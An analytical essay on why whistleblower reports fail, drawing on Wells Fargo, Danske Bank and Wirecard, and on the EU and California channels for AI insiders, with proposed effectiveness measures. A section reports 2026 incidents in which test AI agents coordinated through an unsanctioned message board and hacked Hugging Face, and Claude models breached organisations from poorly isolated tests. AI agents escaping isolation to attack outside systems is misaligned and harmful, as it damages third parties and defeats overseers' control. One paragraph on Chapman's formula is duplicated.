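Branch employees at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, mostly because their managers pressed them to meet sales targets. The Los Angeles Times exposed the practice in October 2013. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to two federal regulators and the city and county of Los Angeles.

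Wells Fargo's own staff had reported sales misconduct for years, according to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors published after hiring a law firm to investigate. Internal investigators counted 63 cases of "gaming" (manipulating sales to earn bonuses or reach targets) in 2000, and expected 680 in 2004. Allegations of sales misconduct later rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. The bank also grew over that period, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled.

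The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also saw the hotline figures. *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020), a report by the Treasury Department's inspector general, reconstructs what OCC examiners did with them. The first row of the table comes from the directors' inquiry, and the others come from the inspector general's report.

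| Date | What the recipients knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | The bank's investigators wrote that employees felt they couldn't reach their targets without cheating, and advised lowering or abolishing the targets | The chief auditor and several others received the report, but there is no evidence that it went any higher |
| January 2010 | OCC examiners had read of 521 hotline complaints about sales in nine months | They asked the head of the branch network, Carrie Tolstedt, who said the bank encouraged valid complaints and dealt with them |
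| July 2010 | OCC examiners looked at 14 hotline cases on a range of subjects | They found the bank's handling satisfactory |
| 2011 | The OCC had planned another look at the hotline | It dropped the plan because of the 2010 review |
| 2013 | Sales had been the leading subject of hotline reports in each of the past three years | Examiners reviewed the hotline's procedures but didn't test how the bank had investigated individual allegations |
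| January 2014 | The bank said it had dismissed 30 employees | The OCC scheduled a review of sales practices for its 2015 financial year |

Inside the bank, the warnings got through five of the six steps. Employees noticed the misconduct and reported it, and the reports reached an investigations group that apparently felt no pressure to be lenient. The group confirmed many of the allegations, and the bank dismissed the employees responsible. The warnings failed at the sixth step, because senior managers treated each case as one person's dishonesty and kept the sales targets that had produced the misconduct.

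The hotline was good by the usual measures, since it received plenty of reports, investigators substantiated many of them, and the bank took firm action. In December 2013, two months after the first newspaper article, the bank's auditors rated its process for detecting sales violations "effective", partly because managers dismissed people whose violations the investigators had confirmed. When the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the bank was dismissing about 1% of its branch banking workforce each year for such violations, he took this as proof that the other 99% were behaving well.

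At the OCC, the warning stopped at the fourth step, assessment. Examiners told Treasury OIG that they regarded sales practices as a low risk, had too few compliance staff and trusted the bank's solid reputation. They also had to plan their examinations 6 to 18 months ahead. An honest but overstretched regulator could give the same reasons. But Tolstedt's answer shows how a hotline can reassure people through reports that ought to alarm them. She presented hundreds of complaints about one subject as evidence of a healthy culture, and the examiners didn't test that explanation.

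The regulator also handled reports sent directly to it poorly. According to the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), its bank supervisors received 14 whistleblower cases about the bank's sales practices between March 2012 and September 2016, and had no documentation on file for eight of them. The OCC has since set up a single system to track such cases and now requires examiners to analyse complaints at least once a year.

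The inquiries differ on what the board was told. The directors found that nobody had flagged sales practices to them as a noteworthy risk before 2014. The OCC found that the board had regularly received reports since 2005 in which sales violations were the largest category of hotline cases. Both findings can be true if the figures were in a long report and nobody drew attention to them. But the directors were judging their own conduct, and Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that they had largely ignored the board's role in the scandal.

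The directors' lawyers had found no pattern of retaliation against employees who complained. That finding is weak because the review was unfinished and only three of the eleven former employees they approached agreed to talk.

### Danske Bank and a report the auditors confirmed

One insider's report at Danske Bank, Denmark's largest, led quickly to an audit. Howard Wilkinson, who ran the bank's trading business in the Baltic countries, wrote to senior staff in Copenhagen on 27 December 2013 that the Estonian branch was knowingly dealing with criminals. One of the branch's customers, a British partnership, had filed false accounts.

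The Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle investigated for the bank and published its findings in September 2018. Internal auditors had gone to Estonia within weeks of Wilkinson's report and confirmed serious problems. The bank then took some measures but never properly investigated his allegations, and it needed about two more years to close the branch's business with foreign customers. The warning therefore weakened between the fifth step and the sixth. The public learned the scale of the problem only after the Danish newspaper Berlingske began reporting on it in 2017.

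Those customers moved around €200 billion through the branch between 2007 and 2015, though nobody has established how much of it was criminal. Wilkinson wrote after seven of those nine years had passed, so even an immediate response would have come too late to stop much of the money. The law firm also concluded that the chairman and the chief executive had not breached their legal duties. That conclusion deserves more caution than the dates do, because the bank was paying for the investigation.

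### Wirecard and a regulator with another suspect

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. The country's financial regulator, BaFin, had received information from a whistleblower by early 2019, when the Financial Times was publishing similar allegations.

BaFin asked the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, a private body that checked company accounts on the state's behalf, to examine Wirecard. The panel had few staff and no power to carry out a forensic investigation, and it hadn't finished when the company failed. Meanwhile, BaFin pursued the theory that investors were spreading false stories to profit from a fall in the share price. It banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

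The European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed the case in November 2020 and found shortcomings at both bodies, including poor coordination between them. The warning had reached a public authority but stalled at the fifth step, where investigators couldn't search for the missing money. Germany has since given BaFin sole responsibility for checking company accounts, with stronger powers to investigate.

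BaFin had some reason to be suspicious, since some investors stood to gain if the shares fell. But someone with a financial motive can still be right, and BaFin could have investigated both possibilities equally hard.

### What disasters can't show

These cases show how warnings fail, but not how often. Suppose there are 100 serious problems at a group of companies, and employees report 60 of them. Recipients correct 45 of those in time and ignore the other 15. If one in five of the 55 uncorrected problems becomes a public scandal, there will be 11 scandals, three of which followed an ignored report. An investigator who starts with the scandals will find only those three reports, all of them ignored, even though reports led to the correction of 45 of the 100 problems.

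If recipients instead correct only five of the 60, there will be 19 scandals, 11 of which followed an ignored report. The investigator again finds only failures, although the channels are now nine times worse. The share of scandals with an earlier report does rise, from 27% to 58%, so researchers could learn something from a complete list of failures, but not from three famous ones, which are famous partly because somebody ignored a warning.

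Backward tracing also misses some failures. In the first example, 12 of the 15 ignored reports concern problems that never become public, so no inquiry will examine them, and the company may continue to believe it was right to close them.

Hindsight also makes the crucial report look more obvious than it was. If a regulator receives 500 accusations of false accounting in a year and five are correct, each has a 1% chance of being right unless its evidence sets it apart. After a company collapses, people read the one letter about it and forget the other 499. A fair inquiry would examine the other reports that arrived at the same time and consider whether a competent reader could have picked out the right one.

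Wells Fargo and its regulator do badly on this test. The warning was hundreds of reports on the same subject, which topped the hotline's list year after year. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum also fell, from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, which suggests that customers didn't want many of the accounts. Danske Bank does badly too, because its own auditors had confirmed serious problems. The case against BaFin is weaker because BaFin had a plausible rival explanation, at least at first.

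### Why successes are hard to find

A company that removes a danger after a report has little reason to tell the public how close it came to hurting someone. Confidentiality also keeps outsiders from checking how much a tip contributed. The SEC, for example, withholds details that could identify whistleblowers. Even people with access to all the files would find it difficult to prove that harm would have happened without the report.

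One of the best-documented exceptions comes from aviation. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an air traffic control instruction and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. They reported it to a safety programme that United had recently set up, and the airline warned all its pilots. Six weeks after the near miss, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA recounts this in its history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential channel for the whole industry that opened in 1976. Before then, airlines had no such way to share warnings.

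The TWA crash showed that the danger was real, and United's pilots had learned of it in time, though nobody can prove that another United plane would have crashed without the warning. The United report was easier to act on than those at Wells Fargo because it didn't accuse any executives and correcting the problem cost the airline almost nothing. Investigators found United's warning only because they were looking into the TWA crash.

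## The reporting channels open to AI insiders

The United crew reported a near miss that had already happened, and any pilot could understand it from the chart. An engineer at an AI developer may want to report that a model could break out of its test environment, or that managers cut a safety test short before a launch. Possibly nothing has gone wrong yet and the company is breaking no rule. EU and California lawmakers have recently created channels she could use, but almost no public information exists on what those channels have achieved.

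### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office enforces much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, on behalf of the European Commission. On 24 November 2025, the office opened an online external reporting channel for insiders. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) puts AI insiders in touch with lawyers. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes the channel as the first in the world dedicated to AI professionals.

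The European Commission's whistleblower tool is mainly for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. An insider can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. She also gets a secure inbox where she can follow her report's progress and answer questions while staying anonymous.

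The AI Office has promised to confirm receipt of an insider's report within seven working days and to say within fourteen working days whether it has the authority to handle the case. The insider should receive feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Directive doesn't set the fourteen-day deadline, which is useful because someone who has written to the wrong authority finds out in about three weeks.

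The office runs two other routes, one for complaints from anyone and one for companies that build products on another company's model. Both require the complainant's name, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade site. The general complaints form also excludes breaches of the rules for general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Those rules include the duty to evaluate the most advanced models and reduce the risks they pose. Members of the public therefore can't use the form to report a suspected failure to evaluate a model, so the office depends heavily on insiders for such information.

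Three staff members at the European Commission's AI Office receive all its insider reports, according to AIWI, and they need the reporter's consent to share identifying details with third parties. Agence Europe reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Three people may be enough to read the reports that come in. Germany's federal reporting office had seven handlers for about 1,800 reports a year, though they were badly stretched.

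The German office must pass reports on and often never learns the outcome. The AI Office has the big advantage that it can demand documents from a developer and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. For someone worried about a danger, an order to fix it would be a better result than a fine.

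AIWI advised the office on the channel's policies, so its praise is not fully independent. But it cautions that it can't verify the confidentiality protections in practice and that the office has yet to prove it can enforce the law.

### Eight months without legal protection

When the tool opened, the Directive's ban on retaliation did not yet cover reports about breaches of the AI Act. The Commission said this protection would begin on 2 August 2026, although reports on related matters such as product safety or data protection might already qualify (quoted in Law Society Gazette, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025). AIWI argued that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the Directive covered it from the start. An employee who relied on that argument would have learned whether it was right only after losing her job and going to court.

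The AI Office also gained its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For just over eight months before that, insiders could report on those rules to an office that could not yet compel a developer to follow them. Both security incidents described below happened during those months. The office could still have asked a developer questions informally, and a good report received in May would have been useful once enforcement began in August.

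OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Employees in California can use the tool, but AIWI explains that EU protection against retaliation covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law. AIWI also points out that people outside the United States received 20% of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021, so insiders do use foreign channels. Unlike the AI Office, however, the SEC pays whistleblowers.

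### Twenty submissions, then no figure at all

As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the AI Office's tool has received or what came of them.

The nearest comparison is a tool that the European Commission opened on 30 April 2024 for reports about breaches of the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms treat their users and competitors. The tool received 20 submissions by the end of that year, according to the Commission's *Annual report on Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2025). That averages two or three a month, and fewer than three for each of the seven companies that the law covered. The Commission did not say how many were useful.

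A year later, the European Commission did not publish even the number of reports. Its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) never mentions the whistleblower tool, though it counts 36 planned mergers and acquisitions that the platforms notified and 319 contributions to a public consultation. It also covers fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, without indicating whether an insider helped with either case. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict the missing total. The Commission may be protecting its sources, since there are so few reports, but a yearly total would hardly identify anyone.

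If AI insiders reported at the same rate, the AI Office would have received about 30 reports in the first year of its tool. This is only a guess, since the two laws cover different companies and different kinds of wrongdoing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq dates them to 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, which anyone could have noticed without inside information. Another asked developers about the security of their models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. An insider may have prompted some of those questions, but so may the newspapers, which had been reporting AI security failures for weeks. Until the office explains where its leads come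 from, the requests are evidence that it is active, but not that its whistleblower tool works.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires each large frontier developer to have an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. The law defines these as developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

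| | EU AI Office tool | SB 53 internal channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A public authority | The developer |
| Who may use it | Anyone with a professional connection to the provider | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | Breaches of the AI Act, and other activities that endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
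| News for the reporter | Receipt in seven working days, feedback in three to six months | An update every month |
| News for the company's leaders | No fixed rule | Officers and directors see reports and responses every quarter, except any report that accuses them |

The monthly update has to cover the state of the investigation and what the developer has done in response. This duty is stronger than the Directive's single round of feedback, because a company that is doing nothing has to either tell the reporter so every month or lie to her. The quarterly report to directors may help less, since Wells Fargo's board had also received regular hotline figures, according to the bank's regulator.

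The channel's biggest weakness is how few people can use it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards. Suppose an engineer who maintains test computers notices that one that should be isolated can reach the internet. If assessing or managing safety risks isn't part of her job, SB 53 may not cover her, although she could be the only person who has seen the problem. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a breach of some other law, but an open internet connection may not break any.

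SB 53 also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. The risk must be one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An employee who expects a smaller disaster depends on her employer's willingness to listen.

Covered employees can also report to California's Attorney General, who must publish an anonymised summary of these reports every year from January 2027. The summary could become the world's first official count of warnings from AI insiders. But it won't include the number of internal reports, because developers have to share those only with their own officers and directors. It may also contain little information, since only a handful of companies are large enough to need the internal channel, and the Attorney General must leave out anything that could identify a reporter.

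### New York and Washington

On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged people who knew of "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct at AI companies to report it, according to Gurrieri (2026), in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*. They can do so through a confidential online portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists three laws she could use to act on a report. A state data security law and the federal law against computer hacking already apply. The third, New York's RAISE Act, will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly, starting on 1 January 2027.

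James's appeal may produce more reports than the portal alone would, as publicity did for the American workplace safety agency. But the agency was announcing violations it had already caught, while James was only promising action.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares it with those of California and New York. At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and AIWI was still calling it "envisioned" that November. The bill would ban retaliation against AI workers who report certain dangers to public safety, even if no law has been broken, but it would not require anyone to act on a report.

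### What developers publish about their own channels

OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024. It published its policy on raising concerns later that year, after the press revealed exit agreements that discouraged former employees from criticising the company. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to tell the responsible executive anonymously if they thought the company was breaking that policy. Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's general code of conduct, which was not written with dangerous models in mind.

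In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 has since required the largest of them to have an internal channel, but not to publish statistics. None of the three appears to publish how many safety reports it receives, how many it confirms or what it changes as a result.

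A published policy at least lets employees and outsiders check some important details before anything goes wrong, such as who would investigate a report about the chief executive. AIWI has campaigned for developers to publish their policies.

AIWI also surveyed insiders at frontier AI companies in 2025 and concluded that they urgently needed a dedicated external channel. One insider wanted to be certain that sharing information through it was "both authorized and appropriate". Another thought it would make whistleblowing routine. These answers suggest that some people stay silent because they are unsure what they are allowed to disclose, which is plausible in an industry with so many trade secrets. But AIWI selected the quotations, and people who say they would value a channel may never use it.

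### How the 2026 security incidents came to light

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 offer a rough check on these channels. In both, a developer's AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by running programs.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

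METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later examined the agents' records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not meant to use. About 700 of them joined the attack. The evidence was in OpenAI's own systems, but the dates suggest that nobody there understood it in time. If so, the warning failed at noticing, the first of the six steps, and no reporting channel could have helped once the attack had begun.

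A report could have helped earlier. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, claiming that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. The state has yet to prove its claim, and many accidents look foreseeable afterwards. But if the state is right, somebody at OpenAI may have seen the flaw before July and may have told a manager, the hotline or an authority. The lawsuit could reveal such a report, as inquiries did at Wells Fargo and Danske Bank.

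On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a set-up mistake had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. The tests dated back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest problems from the developer, though three or four months late. Hugging Face's announcement two weeks earlier may have given Anthropic a reason to check its own tests.

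As far as the public record shows, neither breach first became known through an insider's report, though unpublished reports may exist. An Anthropic engineer could have found the open connection and reported it internally, and the company's announcement would have looked much the same. An OpenAI employee could have written to the AI Office in the spring and still be waiting for an answer. Confidentiality rules would keep both reports from the public.

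Insiders have spoken up in other ways. The Los Angeles Times describes a public reckoning in recent months over insiders' claims that AI is developing too fast and threatens humanity. Some may have tried an internal channel first and given up on it, while others may have thought a compliance officer could do little about a worry that large.

### Dangers that break no law

The law defines securities fraud, so the SEC can tell an accountant fairly precisely what to report, but many of the things that worry AI workers have no such definition. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity.

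The attack on Hugging Face shows how large the gap can be. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the attack. California's governor had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. Breaking into a company's computers is usually a crime when a person does it. An insider could usefully have reported the badly isolated test that preceded the attack, but running that test was probably not a crime.

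Besides breaches of the law, the AI Office's channel accepts information about the internal governance of AI companies and "other activities" that could endanger health or public trust, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*. But because the Directive's protection is tied to breaches, an employee who reports other concerns may later find that they have no legal protection. SB 53 is better in this respect because it protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger even if the developer has broken no rule.

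Reports of AI danger are also harder to prove right. A company accused of false accounting may eventually have to correct its accounts, which vindicates the person who reported it. Suppose a researcher reports that a model has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident each year, while her managers put the chance at 0.1%. Five years pass without an accident. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should lower the researcher's chance of being right only from 50% to about 48%. Her managers will probably feel that they have won the argument, though five years without an accident is weak evidence for their estimate.

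If managers believe an insider's warning and fix the model, no accident happens, and they can't show that one would have happened otherwise. A sceptical director can then call the money they spent a waste. United's warning to its pilots cost almost nothing, so nobody needed to prove it was worthwhile, but delaying a new model can cost a developer a great deal.

This makes false alarms a serious objection to acting on every report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one report in 50 describes a real danger and that a month's delay costs $100 million. A developer that halted its work for a month after each report would spend $5 billion for every real danger it found. If it instead spent $200,000 investigating each report and halted only when investigators confirmed the danger, it would spend $110 million. The lower figure assumes that investigators can tell the real danger from the 49 false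 alarms, and whether they can depends on what each report claims.

Some reports are easy to check. An investigator could have tested whether Anthropic's supposedly isolated computers were connected to the internet, probably within an afternoon. Nobody would have had to agree on how dangerous the models were, because the company plainly hadn't intended the computers to be connected. It's much harder to check a claim that a model would deceive its developers if it had the chance. Investigators can run experiments, but a model that behaves well in them may behave differently elsewhere, and experts may draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

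New laws can turn some of these disagreements into checkable questions. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control over the model, so failing to assess such a risk can now be a breach. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not publishing promised risk assessments, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group didn't need an insider to make this allegation, because anyone can check whether a document has been published.

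Only an insider is likely to know that a developer carried out its published assessment carelessly or removed a worrying result from it. An authority could use emails and earlier drafts to verify that a result was removed, as in a fraud case. To judge whether the assessment was careless, it would probably have to repeat some of the tests. The AI Office has the power to do that and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, but a compliance officer running a telephone hotline would have to ask the research team whose work the insider had criticised.

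## Measures that could separate a warning system from reassurance

AI developers and the AI Office publish almost nothing about what happens to insiders' reports. Companies in other industries publish more, but their usual figures, such as the number of reports and the share they confirm, can look the same whether a hotline warns of danger or only reassures. A better measure would differ between the two and be hard to improve without improving the channel.

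In *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Nowers and Terracol (2025) set out 74 indicators for Transparency International, including the outcome of each report, the reasons for closing it and the reporter's satisfaction. AIWI's *AI Companies* says AI developers should publish similar results, along with the share of reporters who later left. None of the six developers that AIWI rated was doing so at the time.

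Neither proposal includes a way to measure which problems the channel missed, how early its warnings came or how it handles test reports. Nowers and Terracol advise telling directors about "missed whistleblowing cases", but they don't explain how to count them. The measures of coverage, lead time and test results below are therefore new proposals, as is the model record at the end.

### Coverage of problems found by other routes

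Coverage is the share of serious problems revealed by other routes that someone had already reported through the channel. Those routes could include an outside evaluator, a customer, a journalist or an accident. If other routes reveal 20 serious problems and the channel had already received reports of 6, its coverage is 30%. With only 20 problems, this estimate is rough and is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 54%.

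A channel that warns of danger should have received reports about many of the 20 problems, while one that mainly reassures may have received few, even if it is full of reports about expenses and rude managers. A report that the company received and ignored still counts towards coverage, so the record also needs to show how many of the 6 problems somebody acted on before they came out.

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) used this method in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). It took cases of patient harm from an earlier study and checked whether the hospitals' own incident-reporting and surveillance systems had recorded them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events. Their systems had missed 49% of these, and it was unclear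 whether they had captured another 16%. The systems therefore captured between 35% and 51% of the events.

HHS OIG's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, cites the inspectors' 2012 finding that hospitals missed 86% of such events. Coverage can therefore show change over time, provided that both studies counted events in the same way. The memo also found that hospitals had passed on only 5 of the 15 recorded events that they had to report to outside authorities, so a good internal record may do little for anyone outside the organisation.

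California will soon have the records for a similar check. Under the state's *SB 53*, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and covered employees can report dangers to the Attorney General. The two offices could compare their files to count how many incidents an insider had reported first. The number would probably be tiny for years, because the law defines such incidents narrowly.

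### Estimating the problems nobody found

Two overlapping lists of problems can also give an estimate of how many are missing from both. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They tag the animals they catch, release them and see how many of the next catch have tags. Epidemiologists apply the method to lists of patients, as *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains.

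Suppose the channel held 12 real, serious problems and other routes revealed 20, including 6 of those 12. The channel therefore held 30% of the problems the other routes revealed. If those routes were equally likely to find any problem, whether or not the channel held it, the channel's 12 problems should also be about 30% of the total, which gives an estimate of 12 × 20 / 6 = 40. The two lists contain 26 different problems between them, so about 14 remain that nobody has found.

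With lists this short, Chapman's formula reduces the bias. *Hepatitis A surveillance* used it to estimate total hepatitis A cases from two lists. For the invented channel, the formula gives (12 + 1) × (20 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 = 38 problems, with a 95% range of about 23 to 53. The true total can't be below 26, because people already know of that many.

 

For the invented channel, the estimate is (12 + 1) × (20 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 = 38 problems, with a 95% range of about 23 to 53. The true total can't be below 26, because people already know of that many.

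The estimate overstates the channel's coverage if people who leak have usually reported internally first. Suppose that in 4 of the 6 overlapping cases, an engineer used the channel, got no response and then went to a journalist. Those problems are on the second list because the channel failed, yet they raise its estimated coverage. Without the 4 leaks, other routes found 16 problems, 2 of which had also been reported through the channel. Estimated coverage drops to 12.5%, and the estimated total rises to 12 × 16 / 2 = 96.

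Researchers who count deaths also have to deal with lists that depend on each other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes how a doctor may learn that a death was work-related because the police and labour inspectors already know, so the death appears on several lists. One remedy is to merge the dependent lists, as *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* did with two official sources before comparing them with church records. A company could merge hotline reports with leaks and compare them with problems that auditors found independently. Testing for dependence requires an additional source, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three.

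Nowers and Terracol suggest asking employees in a survey whether they reported externally before, after or at the same time as they reported internally. The answers would show how often leaks follow failed reports, though they don't propose the question for this purpose.

Conversely, coverage can make a very good channel look poor, because problems that are corrected in time may not come to light later. Suppose there are 40 serious problems, and 20 are reported through the channel, of which 16 are corrected in time. Other routes later reveal half of the 24 that remain, including 2 that had been reported through the channel. Coverage is then 2 / 12, or 17%, although half the problems were reported through the channel. To avoid this, auditors should look for past problems whether or not anyone has corrected them. At an AI developer, they could pick 50 old tests at random and check which ones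 had a faulty connection to the internet at any point.

### Lead time

If an engineer reports a badly isolated test on 3 March and an outside evaluator discovers it on 1 July, the lead time is 120 days. It is 120 days whether the developer disconnected the computers on 10 March or only after the evaluator called, so the record should also include the date of the first protective step.

If a channel works as a warning system, reports arrive early and the organization soon takes a protective step. Reports may arrive just as early at a channel that only reassures, but the organization does nothing until somebody outside finds out. Wells Fargo wasted most of the years of lead time that its hotline provided.

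Nowers and Terracol measure the time from a report's arrival to its closure, but their shortest category, "under 3 months", is too coarse for a danger that could do harm within days.

A company could make its figures look better by recording a report as received only when a handler opens it, which would hide part of any delay. An automatic time stamp on submission, with a copy for the reporter, would prevent this. The company could also claim that a vague old complaint was an early warning, so someone who doesn't know how the complaint was handled should decide whether it described the problem.

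### Serious reports and reasons for closing them

Another measure is the share of serious reports that lead to an information request, an inspection or a changed decision. For an AI developer, an inspection could mean an engineer repeating a test, and a changed decision could mean delaying a launch. The three need separate counts, because asking a team for information takes very little effort, while delaying a launch can be very expensive.

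Someone outside the accused team should judge whether a report would be serious if true as soon as it arrives, because handlers who grade reports after investigating can call the ones they neglected minor. If the channel works as a warning system, serious reports, including those that accuse an executive, should lead to inspections much more often than minor ones. Both kinds would get equally polite replies and rarely change a decision if the channel only reassures.

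Nowers and Terracol also count reports that led an organisation to correct a weakness in its policies or controls, even if it found no wrongdoing. This measure suits AI developers particularly well, because a dangerous test may not break any rule.

The reasons for closing the other reports show at what stage warnings stop. Nowers and Terracol distinguish between reports where investigators found no wrongdoing, reports where they lacked evidence, and reports outside the channel's remit. A channel that warns of danger should close most of its serious reports only after someone has checked the claim. If it closes most of them as too vague or outside its remit, it is more likely to be only reassuring, although some reports really are too vague.

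Handlers can easily choose a more flattering reason for closing a file. An outsider could reread a random sample of closed files, especially those closed without an inspection, and ask whether a competent engineer would have closed them. Successful appeals by reporters, which Nowers and Terracol also count, are a weaker check because many people won't appeal.

### Test reports and the rule of three

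Soltes's inquiries showed that outsiders can test a hotline with few resources. A yearly measure could be the share of fictitious reports that reach, within a fixed time, someone able to judge them. A channel that warns should pass a difficult technical report to an engineer, while one that reassures may only send a prompt reply.

A perfect test result does not show that a reporting channel never fails. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for complications they have not yet seen. If there are no failures in *n* trials, the upper 95% limit for the failure rate is about 3 / *n*. After 30 test reports without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

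The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures. If the channel fails on 10% of reports, the chance that it handles 30 in a row correctly is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance is 21%, so a perfect score would not be very surprising. A company would need about 300 tests in a row without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

That limit is deliberately pessimistic and isn't a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. A regulator shouldn't, for instance, multiply the worst cases for the six steps and treat the product as the channel's likely performance.

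By the same rule, a year without reports is weak evidence about a small workforce. Suppose SB 53 covers 60 of a developer's employees and none of them files a report in a year. The true rate could still be 5 reports per 100 employees, about three times the median among NAVEX's customers. At that median rate, 60 employees would file about one report a year on any subject, and none in 37% of years.

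Companies could game the tests by choosing easy ones or warning staff when to expect them. An outsider should therefore write the test reports and choose the dates, and a few directors should know about the exercise. The results apply only to the kinds of report the outsider sent, so a test using 30 simple questions sent through a web form reveals little about how the company would handle an accusation against the head of research.

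### What happens to reporters afterwards

AIWI suggests publishing the percentage of whistleblowers who leave the company. Because people change jobs often in the AI industry, that figure should be compared with the rate for similar colleagues. If 5 of 20 named reporters leave within a year, while 12% of similar colleagues do, the reporters' rate is about twice as high. But a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the company should combine several years of data before drawing a firm conclusion.

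Counting departures also misses quieter punishment. One AI insider told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. To detect this, Nowers and Terracol suggest asking workers about exclusion from meetings, rude treatment and gossip. If someone complains of retaliation, they suggest asking that person again six months or a year after the case closes.

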